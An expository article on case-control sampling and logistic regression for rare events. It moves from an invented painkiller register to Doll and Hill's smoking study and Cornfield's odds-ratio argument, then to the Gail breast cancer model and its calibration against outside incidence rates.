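# Case-control designs and rare-events logistic regression

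## Sampling by outcome and the terms used to describe it

In a case-control study, investigators select people or records by outcome. They collect cases in which an event occurred, such as an illness, a war or a fraudulent payment, add a comparison group, and look back for differences between the two. The term comes from epidemiology, and econometricians call the procedure choice-based sampling. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended it to political scientists for yes-or-no outcomes with dozens to thousands of times fewer events than non-events. The design reduces the cost of collecting data, but the sample misrepresents how common the outcome is and can misrepresent the population in other ways.

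### One million records

Suppose a health register has 1,000,000 records, one per person, all covering the same year. In 1,000 of them, the person went to hospital with a certain kind of internal bleeding, so the event share is 0.1%. A researcher wants to know whether a common painkiller makes such bleeds more likely. The register has no column for painkillers, so someone has to read each person's prescriptions by hand, and she can pay for this to be done for 2,000 people.

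If a researcher draws 2,000 records at random from a register of 1,000,000, of which 1,000 record a bleed, she should expect about two bleeds and has a 14% chance of getting none. To expect 1,000 bleeds from random sampling, she would have to read the entire register. If she instead takes all 1,000 records with a bleed and a random 1,000 of the 999,000 without one, she gets 1,000 bleeds by reading only 2,000 records. A sample in which the rare outcome is more common than in the population is called an *enriched* sample.

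Half the people in the enriched sample had a bleed because she chose to include equal numbers of bleeds and non-bleeds. If she had taken three non-bleeds for every bleed, the share would have been 25%. If the register had held 100,000 bleeds and she had taken 1,000 of those and 1,000 non-bleeds, the share would also have been 50%, so the 0.1% can't be calculated from it.

### Cases, controls and where they come from

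A *case* is a unit in which the outcome occurred. A *control* is a unit that the investigator samples to represent the population that produced the cases. Epidemiologists call that population the *source population* or the *study base*; *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide for transplant doctors, uses both names for the same pool of patients. In the invented example, the source population is the register, a known list that includes every patient who could be counted as a bleed. This makes it easier to identify than the source population of a hospital that studies its own patients, which has no such list.

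One way to think about the source population is to imagine a *cohort* study that would be too expensive to run. The investigators would start with people who are free of the outcome and at risk of it, sort them by exposure, and follow them to see who develops it. An *exposure* is any characteristic whose link with the outcome is in question, such as a drug, a habit or a gene, and it need not be harmful. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) quotes a textbook definition along these lines, in which the case-control investigator finds the same cases that the cohort study would have found but samples the population they came from instead of counting all of it.

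In *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, Nascimento, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026) require that a control be someone who would have entered the study as a case had the event happened to them, and that exposure play no part in the choice. A person who had left the country before the year began does not meet the first requirement, because the register would have missed any bleed they had.

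The controls in the example all had no bleed during the year. Some designs instead draw controls from the whole population, including people who later become cases. According to *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, the properties of the odds ratio depend on how the investigator chose the controls.

### Risk, odds and rate

Suppose that somebody did read all million records, and that the result was this:

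| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 500 | 199,500 | 200,000 |
| No painkiller | 500 | 799,500 | 800,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *risk* is the average probability of the event over the study period. Among painkiller users, 500 people in 200,000 had a bleed, a risk of 0.25%; among non-users, the risk is 0.0625%. King and Zeng call this kind of probability an *absolute risk* to distinguish it from ratios of risks. The *odds* are the number of people with the event divided by the number without it, or p/(1 − p) for a risk p. The users' odds are therefore 500 to 199,500. The *odds ratio* is the odds among the exposed divided by the odds among the unexposed.

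*Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, a chapter in Breslow and Day's 1980 textbook for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, defines a *rate* as the number of events divided by the total observation time, counting only the time that people spend free of the disease. If the bleeds fall evenly over the year, each person with a bleed contributes half a year on average, so the users contribute 199,750 person-years in total and the non-users 799,750.

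| | Painkiller | No painkiller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, per 100,000 people | 250.0 | 62.50 | 4.000 |
| Odds, per 100,000 people without a bleed | 250.6 | 62.54 | 4.008 |
| Rate, per 100,000 person-years | 250.3 | 62.52 | 4.004 |

When an outcome is rare, its odds and risk are close enough to treat as equal for most purposes. The odds are the risk p multiplied by 1/(1 − p), which is 1.0025 when p is 0.25%. This factor grows as the outcome becomes more common. A risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.111, and a risk of 50% to odds of 1.

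How rare an outcome must be for the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio depends on how much error is acceptable. In *Authors' Reply*, Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) answered a reader who thought the odds ratio in their study would differ noticeably from the risk ratio. They took risks of 1% and 2.5%, which give a risk ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 2.54, so the difference was small. IARC works through a somewhat more common disease, with yearly rates of 2% in the exposed and 1% in the unexposed over three years. The rate ratio is exactly 2, the odds ratio 2.03 and the risk ratio 1.97. In the invented population in *Case-Control Studies*, 40% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the disease. The risk ratio there is 8 but the odds ratio is 12.7, so reading the odds ratio as a risk ratio would badly overstate the smokers' relative risk.

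### Logistic regression

A table with two rows is enough for one exposure. Bleeding also depends on age, on sex and on whatever else the person takes, and splitting the table by all of these soon breaks down. IARC's *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes how: the subgroups become so many and so small that a lot of them contain only cases or only controls, and their data are effectively lost. *Logistic regression* gets round this by assuming a shape for the relationship between the risk p and the predictors x:

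$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*. The *intercept* β₀ is the log-odds for a unit whose predictors are all zero. Each *slope* is the change in the log-odds when its predictor increases by one and the other predictors are held constant. Because adding to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, a one-unit increase in a predictor with slope β multiplies the odds by e^β.

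With painkiller use as the only predictor (1 for users, 0 for everyone else), the register data give an intercept of −7.377, the log of 500/799,500, and a slope of 1.388, the log of the odds ratio. A user's log-odds are the sum of the two, −5.989, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^5.989). Since e^5.989 is about 399, the probability is 1/400, or 0.25%, the same risk as in the table.

*Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated a million records using an intercept of −7 and a single predictor. Events occurred in 0.1493% of the records, close to the register's share. An intercept of −7 gives a probability of 0.09% when the predictor is zero, and records with other values of the predictor raised the overall share. With an intercept of −13.5, there were two events in a million records.

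Software finds the intercept and slopes by *maximum likelihood*: it looks for the values under which the outcomes that actually occurred would have been most probable. Imagine ten records with one event, and a model that gives every record the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, the chance of getting exactly this string of outcomes is about 0.001. If it is 0.1, the chance is 0.039, and no other value does better, so 0.1 is the estimate. With predictors in the model each record i has its own probability πᵢ, and the quantity to maximize is

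$$\ln L = \sum_{\text{events}} \ln \pi_i + \sum_{\text{non-events}} \ln(1-\pi_i)$$

This formula has no term for how the records were selected. A model with an intercept and no predictors has an intercept of −6.9 when fitted to the full register, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, and an intercept of 0 when fitted to the enriched sample, which corresponds to 50%. The software gives no warning in either case. Researchers use the design because the sampling does not change the odds ratio, and therefore does not change the slope for the painkiller.

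### What sampling does to an estimate

Two *sampling fractions* describe the researcher's plan. She took every case, so f₁ = 1, and 1,000 of the 999,000 non-cases, so f₀ is about 0.001. King and Zeng describe the same plan using the fraction of events in the population, τ (here 0.001), and in the sample, ȳ (here 0.5).

An *inverse-probability weight* is one divided by a unit's chance of selection, which is the number of population units it represents. Each case in the enriched sample represents only itself, while each control represents 999 people. With these weights, the 2,000 records again add up to 1,000,000 people, 0.1% of whom had a bleed. Calculating the weights requires the register's totals, which cannot be recovered from the 2,000 records alone. Analysts can also use such weights when fitting a regression, which matters most when the model is wrong.

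An estimate has *bias* if its average over many repetitions of the study would differ from the true value. In an example from IARC, 382 of 10,000 people fall ill, and the investigators sample all of them along with 10% of the healthy people. The odds ratio is 2.03. If they instead sample 10% of the healthy people who were exposed but only 5% of those who were not, the odds ratio drops to 1.02 and the exposure looks harmless. A study a hundred times the size with the same sampling fractions would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be 1.02.

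*Variance* is the spread of an estimate over those repetitions, and unlike bias of this sort it does shrink as the study grows. What counts in an enriched sample is mostly the number of cases. The usual formula for the variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio adds up one over each of the four counts in the table, so the smallest counts dominate. For the register the 95% confidence intervals come out roughly as follows:

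| Records read | Bleeds | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 2,000, with one bleed in each row of the table | 2 | 0.25 to 64 |
| All cases and 1,000 controls | 1,000 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
| All cases and 5,000 controls | 1,000 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| The whole register | 1,000 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Once she has 5,000 controls, the researcher would gain almost nothing from the other 994,000. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) derives the general result for logistic regression, that the information in such data scales with the number of cases rather than the number of records. It adds that discarding most of the controls may lose no precision at all. Keeping only one control per case does lose some precision, as the table shows, but the loss is small compared with the saving of 998,000 readings.

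A *consistent* estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. Kerr and colleagues point out that the odds of a rare event approximate its risk but are not a consistent estimate of it, because the error remains however much data one collects. Even with an infinite register, the painkiller users' odds would be 0.2506% and their risk 0.25%.

A model is *misspecified* when its assumed form is wrong. For example, if the risk of a bleed hardly depends on age until seventy and then climbs steeply, a model with a single slope for age is misspecified. The fitted slope is a compromise between the slopes for younger and older people, and enriching the sample can change it.

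Of the researcher's 2,000 records, about 700 are for painkiller users, and 500 of those users (71%) had a bleed. Among the non-users the share is 38%. Neither percentage is a patient's actual risk, and their ratio is 1.9, while the true risk ratio is 4. Yet a patient prescribed the painkiller would want to know the risk. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* describes the same problem with the conventional case-control study. Once a factor has proved to matter, people want to know the risk for an individual who has it, and the design alone provides no estimate. The question for any sample chosen by outcome, whether of patients, wars or card payments, is therefore what it can still show about the population it came from.

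## Smoking and lung cancer, and why the odds ratio survives the sampling

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected traffic fumes or tobacco. In *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun counts five case-control studies, published within nine months in 1950, that linked cigarettes to the disease. Doll and Hill reported one of the two largest in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Their table for men has only four numbers, so a reader can work out by hand how the sampling affects it.

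### Twenty London hospitals

Between April 1948 and October 1949, twenty London hospitals sent Doll and Hill 2,370 notifications of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. Four almoners (hospital social workers) visited the patients with a set list of questions. For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, in the same hospital at about the same time. If several patients qualified, she chose the first one on the ward lists who the ward sister thought was well enough to be interviewed.

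Doll and Hill left out 150 people aged 75 or over and 80 whose diagnosis had changed before the visit. No patient refused an interview, but the almoners missed 408 of the remaining 2,140, mostly because the patient had already gone home, was too ill or had died.

They defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year, which took in nearly every man in the study:

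| Men | Lung cancer | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |
| Total | 649 | 649 |

The odds ratio is (647 × 27)/(2 × 622), or 14.0. For the 60 women with lung cancer and their 60 controls it is only 2.5, but few women of that age had smoked for long.

Doll and Hill tested whether chance could explain why 0.3% of the cases but 4.2% of the controls were non-smokers, and found a probability of less than one in a million. They also estimated relative risks, though they did not calculate an odds ratio. They assumed that the patients without lung cancer who lived in Greater London smoked like other Londoners, and used them to estimate how many Londoners smoked each amount. They then divided the number of lung cancer patients who smoked each amount by that estimate. At ages 45 to 74, the estimated risk relative to non-smokers was 6 times as high for people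 who smoked three cigarettes a day, 26 times for twenty and 49 times for thirty-five.

They called these figures speculative and warned that the ratios of patients to population were not actual risks. But calculating the relative risks required less outside information than the method appears to need. The estimated populations of smokers and non-smokers are both proportional to the number of Londoners in the age group, so that number cancels when one ratio is divided by the other.

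### Cornfield's algebra

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, published a general form of this argument in 1951. Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, went through it again five years later. Let P be the share of the population with the disease, p₁ the share of smokers among people who have it, and p₂ the share of smokers among people who do not. The whole population then divides as follows:

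| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | p₁P | p₂(1 − P) |
| Non-smokers | (1 − p₁)P | (1 − p₂)(1 − P) |

The odds of disease in each row are the left-hand entry divided by the right-hand one. Dividing the smokers' odds by the non-smokers' gives

$$\frac{p_1P\,/\,[p_2(1-P)]}{(1-p_1)P\,/\,[(1-p_2)(1-P)]}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

P no longer appears in the equation. The left-hand side is the disease odds ratio, which a cohort study would estimate. It equals the exposure odds ratio on the right, which is the odds of having smoked among people with lung cancer divided by the same odds among people without it. A case-control study can estimate p₁ from its cases and p₂ from its controls, however many of each it samples.

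The argument so far holds whether or not the disease is rare. Rarity matters only if the odds ratio is read as a risk ratio. With Doll and Hill's shares of smokers among cases and controls, an odds ratio of 14.04 corresponds to a risk ratio of 14.03 if one man in a thousand has lung cancer, and 12.7 if one in ten does.

Cornfield's confidence intervals don't require P either. He held the row and column totals of the table fixed and showed that the probability of each possible table then depends only on the odds ratio. Doll and Hill's 1,298 men included 29 non-smokers. If smoking made no difference, about half of these non-smokers should have been cases, but only two were. A university answer key, *KEY (Case-Control Studies)*, gives an exact 95% interval for the odds ratio of 3.5 to 122.2. The interval is this wide because of those two men, who contribute 0.50 of the total of 0.54 in the usual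 variance formula for the log odds ratio.

Cornfield also tabulated 14 studies of smoking and lung cancer, all of which showed a higher risk for smokers, with estimates from 1.2 to 36.4. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives later totals from the 1964 US Surgeon General's report, where 25 case-control studies had a summary odds ratio of 5.43 and seven cohort studies had a summary mortality ratio of 10.8. Lung cancer is too rare for sampling by outcome alone to produce a gap that large. Differing definitions of a smoker might explain part of it, as might hospital controls whose own illnesses came from smoking.

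### Fisher's genotype

If case-control sampling leaves the odds ratio unchanged, the sample leads to the same answer as a census would, but even a census can mislead about causes. Doll and Hill had considered whether a common cause might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later, and could not think of one. R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, proposed a constitutional factor, perhaps a genotype, that caused lung cancer and made people want to smoke.

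Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied in 1959. Their argument starts by granting Fisher's claim. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a share g₁ of smokers and a smaller share g₀ of non-smokers carry the genotype, and that the risk of cancer is r₁ with it and r₀ without it. The risk ratio that a study of smoking would find is

$$R=\frac{g_1r_1+(1-g_1)r_0}{g_0r_1+(1-g_0)r_0}$$

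When we multiply out the inequality R ≤ g₁/g₀, the terms in r₁ cancel and it reduces to g₀ ≤ g₁, which was the assumption. So for the genotype to explain why smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers, which means at most one non-smoker in nine could carry it. R cannot exceed r₁/r₀ either, so the genotype would also have to multiply the risk at least ninefold.

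This requirement is demanding. A genotype found in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers would be a remarkable discovery, but even if it multiplied the risk of cancer by 100, it would produce a risk ratio of only 3.9. Cornfield and colleagues observed that nobody had found or suggested a strong enough agent. Schield, who compiled an annotated bibliography of Cornfield's work, says Fisher never answered them. Schield also quotes the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, who cautioned that the inequality makes a hidden cause of a ninefold risk hard to imagine but does not prove that none exists. The inequality is much weaker evidence against a hidden cause when the risk ratio is 1.5, because many factors are 50% more common in one group than in another.

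### The same result for logistic regression

Cornfield's table has one exposure with two values. Logistic regression allows any number of predictors, and Bayes' rule shows what happens to them. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, give the derivation in three lines. Suppose that a record enters the sample with probability f₁ if it is a case and f₀ if it is not, whatever its predictors x. Among records with the same x, sampling multiplies the number of cases by f₁ and the number of non-cases by f₀. The odds are therefore f₁/f₀ times what they were, and taking logarithms gives

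$$\text{log-odds in the sample}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k+\ln\frac{f_1}{f_0}$$

The added term is the same for every record, so it merges with the intercept and leaves all the slopes alone.

Take an invented population with an intercept of −7 and a slope for smoking of 2.64, the logarithm of 14. An investigator collects every case and one in 1,000 of the non-cases. The added term is ln(1,000), or 6.91, so the sample has an intercept of −0.09 and a slope of 2.64. With a million smokers and a million non-smokers, the counts are:

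| | Cases, all sampled | Non-cases in the population | Non-cases sampled | Risk in the population | Share of cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 12,617 | 987,383 | 987 | 1.26% | 92.7% |
| Non-smokers | 911 | 999,089 | 999 | 0.09% | 47.7% |

The odds ratio is 14 whether one uses the third column or the second. To recover the risks, the investigator subtracts 6.91 from the fitted intercept and converts the log-odds back to probabilities. This is the *intercept correction*, which King and Zeng call prior correction. They write the quantity to subtract in terms of the share of events in the sample, ȳ, and in the population, τ:

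$$\ln\frac{f_1}{f_0}=\ln\left[\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right]$$

For the register of painkiller users, where ȳ is 0.5 and τ is 0.001, the expression equals ln(999), again about 6.91. Doll and Hill's data give an intercept of −2.60, but the table alone is not enough to correct it, because the hospitals did not report what share of London's cases or of its healthy men were in the study. Incidence rates from other sources can supply the missing information.

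### Fitting data sampled backwards

This derivation is difficult to apply to real case-control studies because it treats each record as if it were selected by lottery, so that the number of cases in the sample is random. Doll and Hill instead matched one control to each case, and chance determined how many people in each group had smoked. The likelihood for such data is the product of p(xᵢ | yᵢ), the probability of each person's predictors given the outcome. Logistic software instead maximizes the product of P(yᵢ | xᵢ), the probability of each person's outcome given the predictors.

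Fithian and Hastie credit the validity of the ordinary fit, after the adjustment to the intercept, to J. A. Anderson in 1972 and to Ross Prentice and Ronald Pyke in 1979. The proof begins by pooling n₁ cases and n₀ controls, n people in all. Let q(x) be the distribution of the predictors in the pool and P_S(y | x) the probability of outcome y there. A share n_y/n of the pool has outcome y, so by Bayes' rule

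$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{P_S(y\mid x)\,q(x)}{n_y/n}$$

Multiplying this over everyone in the study splits the likelihood into three factors:

$$\prod_i p(x_i\mid y_i)=\prod_i P_S(y_i\mid x_i)\;\times\;\prod_i q(x_i)\;\times\;\prod_i\frac{n}{n_{y_i}}$$

The product on the far right contains only the numbers of cases and controls, which the investigator chose. Logistic software maximizes the product of the P_S terms, which have the original slopes and an intercept shifted by ln(f₁/f₀). The remaining product, of the q terms, describes how common each combination of predictors is in the pool. Because q is connected with the slopes, the proof must still justify leaving this product out of the maximization.

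However, q is tied to the intercept and slopes, because the average of P_S(case | x) over the pool must equal n₁/n, the pool's share of cases. Assuming nothing about the shape of q resolves this. The best-fitting q then gives each observed person a weight of 1/n, and a logistic regression with an intercept always produces fitted probabilities that add up to the number of cases, so their average is n₁/n. The two separate maxima therefore already satisfy the constraint, and no other combination can fit better.

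In Doll and Hill's table, for example, the software fits a probability of 647/1,269 to each of the 1,269 smokers and 2/29 to each of the 29 non-smokers. Summed over everyone in the table, these probabilities equal 649, the number of cases.

Anderson's proof covered predictors that take a limited set of values. Prentice and Pyke extended it to predictors of any kind and showed that the software's standard errors for the slopes are also valid in large samples. The standard error of the intercept is slightly too large because the software treats the number of cases as random, although the investigator fixed it. With n₁ cases and n₀ controls, the intercept's estimated variance is too large by 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, which is about 0.003 in the London study.

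### Selection, form and labels

The slopes carry over to the population only if selection depends on the outcome alone, the logistic form is correct and the labels are right.

If selection also depends on a predictor, the term ln(f₁/f₀) varies with that predictor, and the variation becomes part of the predictor's estimated slope. In IARC's example, unequal sampling of healthy people halved the odds ratio in this way. Doll and Hill checked for this kind of bias by comparing the 730 patients whom the almoners had picked with the 1,032 patients without lung cancer whom the hospitals had notified, and found similar smoking habits. This suggests that the almoners did not select patients by smoking habits, but it leaves open whether hospital patients in general smoke like the population that produced the cases. Badly chosen controls have spoiled other studies. Selection in London depended on age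 by design, so the data cannot show how the risk of lung cancer changes with age.

With one yes-or-no predictor, the logistic form is always correct, because an intercept and a slope can reproduce any two risks exactly. More predictors can make the form wrong, and Fithian and Hastie construct a case in which sampling equal numbers of cases and controls reverses the sign of a slope.

Mislabelling even a small share of the cases can change the odds ratio greatly when nearly all the cases are exposed. If 10% of the men diagnosed with lung cancer had really had something else and had smoked like the controls, the expected number of non-smokers among the cases would rise from 2 to 4.5, and the odds ratio would fall from 14 to 6.2. Doll and Hill checked nearly every diagnosis after the patient had left hospital or died. A biopsy, an operation or a post-mortem confirmed the diagnosis for 489 of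 the 709 men and women they finally counted as lung cancer cases.

The same checks let them test the smoking histories. The almoners nearly always knew which cancer a patient was thought to have, and might have recorded heavier smoking for lung cancer patients. But they had also interviewed 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Those people's recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer and differed sharply from those of the true cases, which is hard to explain if the interviewing was biased.

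### Why other models lack the property

Sampling by outcome multiplies the odds by a constant. Logistic regression is linear in the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying by a constant means adding one, and the intercept can take that up. A *linear probability model* is linear in the risk itself. A *probit* model passes the sum of intercept and weighted predictors through the cumulative normal curve to get a probability. On neither scale does multiplying the odds amount to adding a constant. The invented population of smokers gives these slopes:

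| Model | Slope in the population | Slope in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Probit | 0.88 | 1.51 |
| Linear probability | 0.012 | 0.45 |

With a single yes-or-no predictor, an analyst who knows f₁/f₀ can convert the sample's probabilities back to the population's and use them to calculate the probit or linear slope. With a continuous predictor such as age, if a probit model holds in the population, the enriched sample does not follow a probit curve, so correcting the intercept cannot fix the ordinary fit. The analyst has to weight the records or build the sampling fractions into the likelihood.

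## Breast cancer risk, and how outside incidence rates restore absolute risk

From their table, Doll and Hill could estimate how much smoking raised the risk of lung cancer, but not any man's probability of developing it. *Projecting Individualized Probabilities of Developing Breast Cancer for White Females Who Are Being Examined Annually* (Gail, Brinton and colleagues, 1989) combined a case-control study with incidence rates so that doctors could tell a woman her own chance of developing breast cancer by a given age. Doctors call the result the Gail model, and the US National Cancer Institute offers a modified version online as the Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool.

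The data came from the Breast Cancer Detection Demonstration Project, an American screening programme. *Review of non-clinical risk models to aid prevention of breast cancer* reports a sample of 2,852 cases and 3,146 controls, all white women. Besides age, the model has four predictors: age at menarche (the first period), age at first live birth, number of previous breast biopsies, and number of first-degree relatives with breast cancer. Gail and colleagues estimated the slopes by logistic regression.

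Medical Algorithms' *The model of Gail et al for predicting the probability of developing breast cancer* reproduces the fitted equation, which gives these relative risks for family history and age at first birth:

| Age at first live birth | No affected relatives | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1.00 | 2.61 | 6.80 |
| 20–24 | 1.24 | 2.68 | 5.78 |
| 25–29, or no births | 1.55 | 2.76 | 4.91 |
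| 30 or over | 1.93 | 2.83 | 4.17 |

These odds ratios approximate rate ratios because breast cancer is rare in any one year. Compared with menarche at 14 or later, menarche at 12 or 13 multiplies the risk by 1.10, and menarche before 12 multiplies it by 1.21. A single biopsy multiplies the risk by 1.70 in women under 50 and by 1.27 in older women.

### One woman's relative risk

Gail (2013), in *Using Risk Models for Breast Cancer Prevention*, a lecture, works through the case of a 40-year-old woman who has no children and whose mother had breast cancer. Her periods began at 14 and she has never had a biopsy. The equation scores "no births" as 2 and one affected relative as 1, and it has a negative term for the combination, so her log relative risk is

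$$2(0.219)+0.958-2(0.191)=1.014$$

and her relative risk is e^1.014, or 2.76. The comparison is with a woman of the same age who has the lowest-risk value of every predictor.

Adding the equation's intercept, −0.749, gives log-odds of 0.265, or a probability of 57%. Like the 71% for the sampled painkiller users, this is a share of a sample enriched with cases, not a risk, and it covers no specific period. Gail's figure for her chance of a diagnosis by age 70 is 11.6%.

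To get from 2.76 to 11.6%, Gail and colleagues needed to know how often women of each age develop breast cancer and how often they die of something else first. An intercept correction like the one for the painkiller register would give the risk over a single fixed period. This woman's risk covers thirty years, during which breast cancer incidence rises steeply, so they used rates by age.

### Attributable risk and the baseline rate

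A population's incidence rate is already an average over women with and without risk factors. Multiplying it by 2.76 would therefore count the risk factors twice. Gail and colleagues first calculated a *baseline rate*, the rate for women with a relative risk of 1:

$$h_1(t)=h_1^*(t)\,(1-AR)$$

Here h₁*(t) is the population's rate at age t, and *AR* is the *attributable risk*, the share of the population's cases that would not occur if every woman had the baseline rate.

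The attributable risk seems to require a survey of risk factors in the whole population. Bruzzi and colleagues showed in 1985 that the cases are enough. Suppose that a share πⱼ of women have risk-factor pattern j, with relative risk rⱼ, and let r̄ be the average relative risk in the population. Women with pattern j then make up a share ρⱼ = πⱼrⱼ/r̄ of the cases. Dividing by rⱼ leaves πⱼ/r̄, and because the πⱼ add up to 1,

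$$\sum_j\frac{\rho_j}{r_j}=\frac{1}{\bar r}=1-AR$$

So 1 − AR is the average of 1/r over the cases. In the painkiller register, half the people with a bleed were users, whose relative risk was 4, and half were non-users, whose relative risk was 1. The average is 0.5/4 + 0.5/1 = 0.625. Multiplying the overall risk of 0.1% by 0.625 gives the non-users' true risk, 0.0625%.

The formula works only if the study's cases have the same mix of risk factors as cases in the population. Clendenen, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Breast cancer risk prediction in women aged 35–50 years*, applied it to a group of ten cohorts but left out one that enrolled only women with a family history. They attributed about 18% of the risk to age at first birth, 8% to biopsies, 7% to family history and under 1% to age at menarche.

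Attributable risk also depends on which predictors the model includes. Arrospide, Forné and colleagues (2013), in *An assessment of existing models for individualized breast cancer risk estimation*, calculated 0.369 for the Gail model in Catalan women and 0.805 for a related model that included breast density. The baseline woman in the second model also has the least dense breasts, so her risk is much lower and more of the population's cases count as excess.

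### Adding up the risk over time

A woman who dies of heart disease at 65 cannot be diagnosed with breast cancer at 68. Epidemiologists call death from other causes a *competing risk*. *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (2019) explains it by imagining that each woman has a time of death for every possible cause, of which only the earliest happens. If h₂(t) is the death rate from other causes and r(t) the woman's relative risk, her probability of a diagnosis between ages a and b is

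$$R=\int_a^b h_1(t)\,r(t)\,\exp\left\{-\int_a^t\left[h_1(u)\,r(u)+h_2(u)\right]du\right\}dt$$

The exponential is the probability that she reaches age t alive and without breast cancer. The factor in front of it is her own rate of diagnosis at that age.

Gail illustrates the effect of competing deaths with 1,000 women aged 60:

| Age | Still at risk at the start | Breast cancer | Deaths from other causes |
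|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 1,000 | 17 | 44 |
| 65–69 | 939 | 20 | 63 |
| 70–74 | 856 | 22 | 89 |

Fifty-nine of them develop breast cancer before 75, an absolute risk of 5.9%. If nobody died of anything else, the risk would be 6.3%.

A 60-year-old with the same history as Gail's 40-year-old also has a relative risk of 2.76, because age changes only the effect of biopsies in this model. If the attributable risk is 0.4, a value chosen for illustration, her rate of breast cancer is 0.6 × 2.76, or 1.66, times the population's. Among 1,000 women like her, 28 would be diagnosed before 65 and 44 would die of other causes, leaving 928. Another 33 would be diagnosed before 70 and 35 more before 75, for a total of 96, or a 15-year risk of 9.6%.

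### When the outside rate is wrong

Suppose the figures in Gail's table are right but the analyst uses breast cancer rates that are twice as high. The risks up to age 75 become:

| 60-year-old woman | Correct rates | Doubled rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk value of every predictor | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Population average | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| No children, mother affected | 9.6% | 18.6% |

The risks nearly double, although large risks grow by a smaller factor because no risk can exceed 100%. The women's ranking by risk stays the same. If the error varied with age, it could also change the ranking of women of different ages.

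Researchers often judge a risk model by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 means that the model ranks no better than chance. Mistakenly doubling the incidence rates would not change the AUC among women of the same age, because the AUC depends only on the ranking, but it would affect treatment. American doctors have used a five-year risk of about 1.67% as the threshold for offering tamoxifen, which roughly halves the incidence of breast cancer but raises the risk of endometrial cancer and blood clots. With doubled rates, a woman whose true risk was 0.9% would have a predicted risk above the threshold.

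### Predicted and observed cases

Researchers test *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, by adding up the predicted risks in a cohort and dividing by the number of cancers that occur. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk*, collected these ratios of expected to observed cases from 24 studies. The pooled ratio for American women was 0.98 for the later version of the model, which predicts only invasive cancer. In one of the closest matches, the later version predicted 159 cancers among 5,969 women who took a placebo in a tamoxifen trial, and 155 occurred.

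The original version had done worse among 115,172 American nurses followed from 1976, predicting a third more cancers than occurred. *Validation of the Gail et al model for predicting individual breast* (1994) reports overprediction in every decile of predicted risk, as would happen if the baseline rate were too high. The nurses had fewer mammograms than women in the screening programme, and Gail and colleagues had warned that their projections were probably most reliable for women who planned a yearly examination. However, less screening explained only part of the overprediction.

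Incidence rates also go out of date. The later version uses American registry rates from 1983 to 1987, and it predicted 13% and 14% too few cancers in two large cohorts that Schonfeld and colleagues followed from the 1990s. When they substituted rates for 1995 to 2003 and kept the relative risks, the ratios of predicted to observed cancers became 1.03 and 1.01, according to HealthDay's *Study highlights need for risk model calibration*. The change moved 13% to 14% of women aged 50 to 55 above the tamoxifen threshold. *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, Zhang's 2020 manual for a software version of the tool, still lists the 1983–87 rates for white women.

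*Validation of the Gail model for predicting individual breast cancer risk* covers 28,104 women who attended a screening project in Singapore. Over ten years, the version of the model for white Americans predicted 758 cancers, but only 409 occurred. The model's relative risks fit these women poorly, as did its incidence rates. Wrong incidence rates alone would inflate the predictions for all groups by much the same factor, but the model predicted 2.1 times as many cancers as occurred among women whose periods began at 14 or later, and only 1.3 times as many among those whose periods began before 12.

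A version for Asian-American women, with relative risks from an Asian-American study and separate incidence rates for Chinese, Japanese, Filipino and other women, predicted 405 cancers in the same Singapore cohort. Its ratio of predicted to observed cancers there was 0.99 over ten years, though it was about 1.4 over the first five. A Korean study found a ratio of 1.29. Wang and colleagues conclude that this version overpredicts by a factor of 1.82 in Asian women, but that figure appears to rest on a mistake. Their table lists a Singapore ratio of 1.85 under the Asian-American version, while the Singapore paper reports that ratio for the version for white women.

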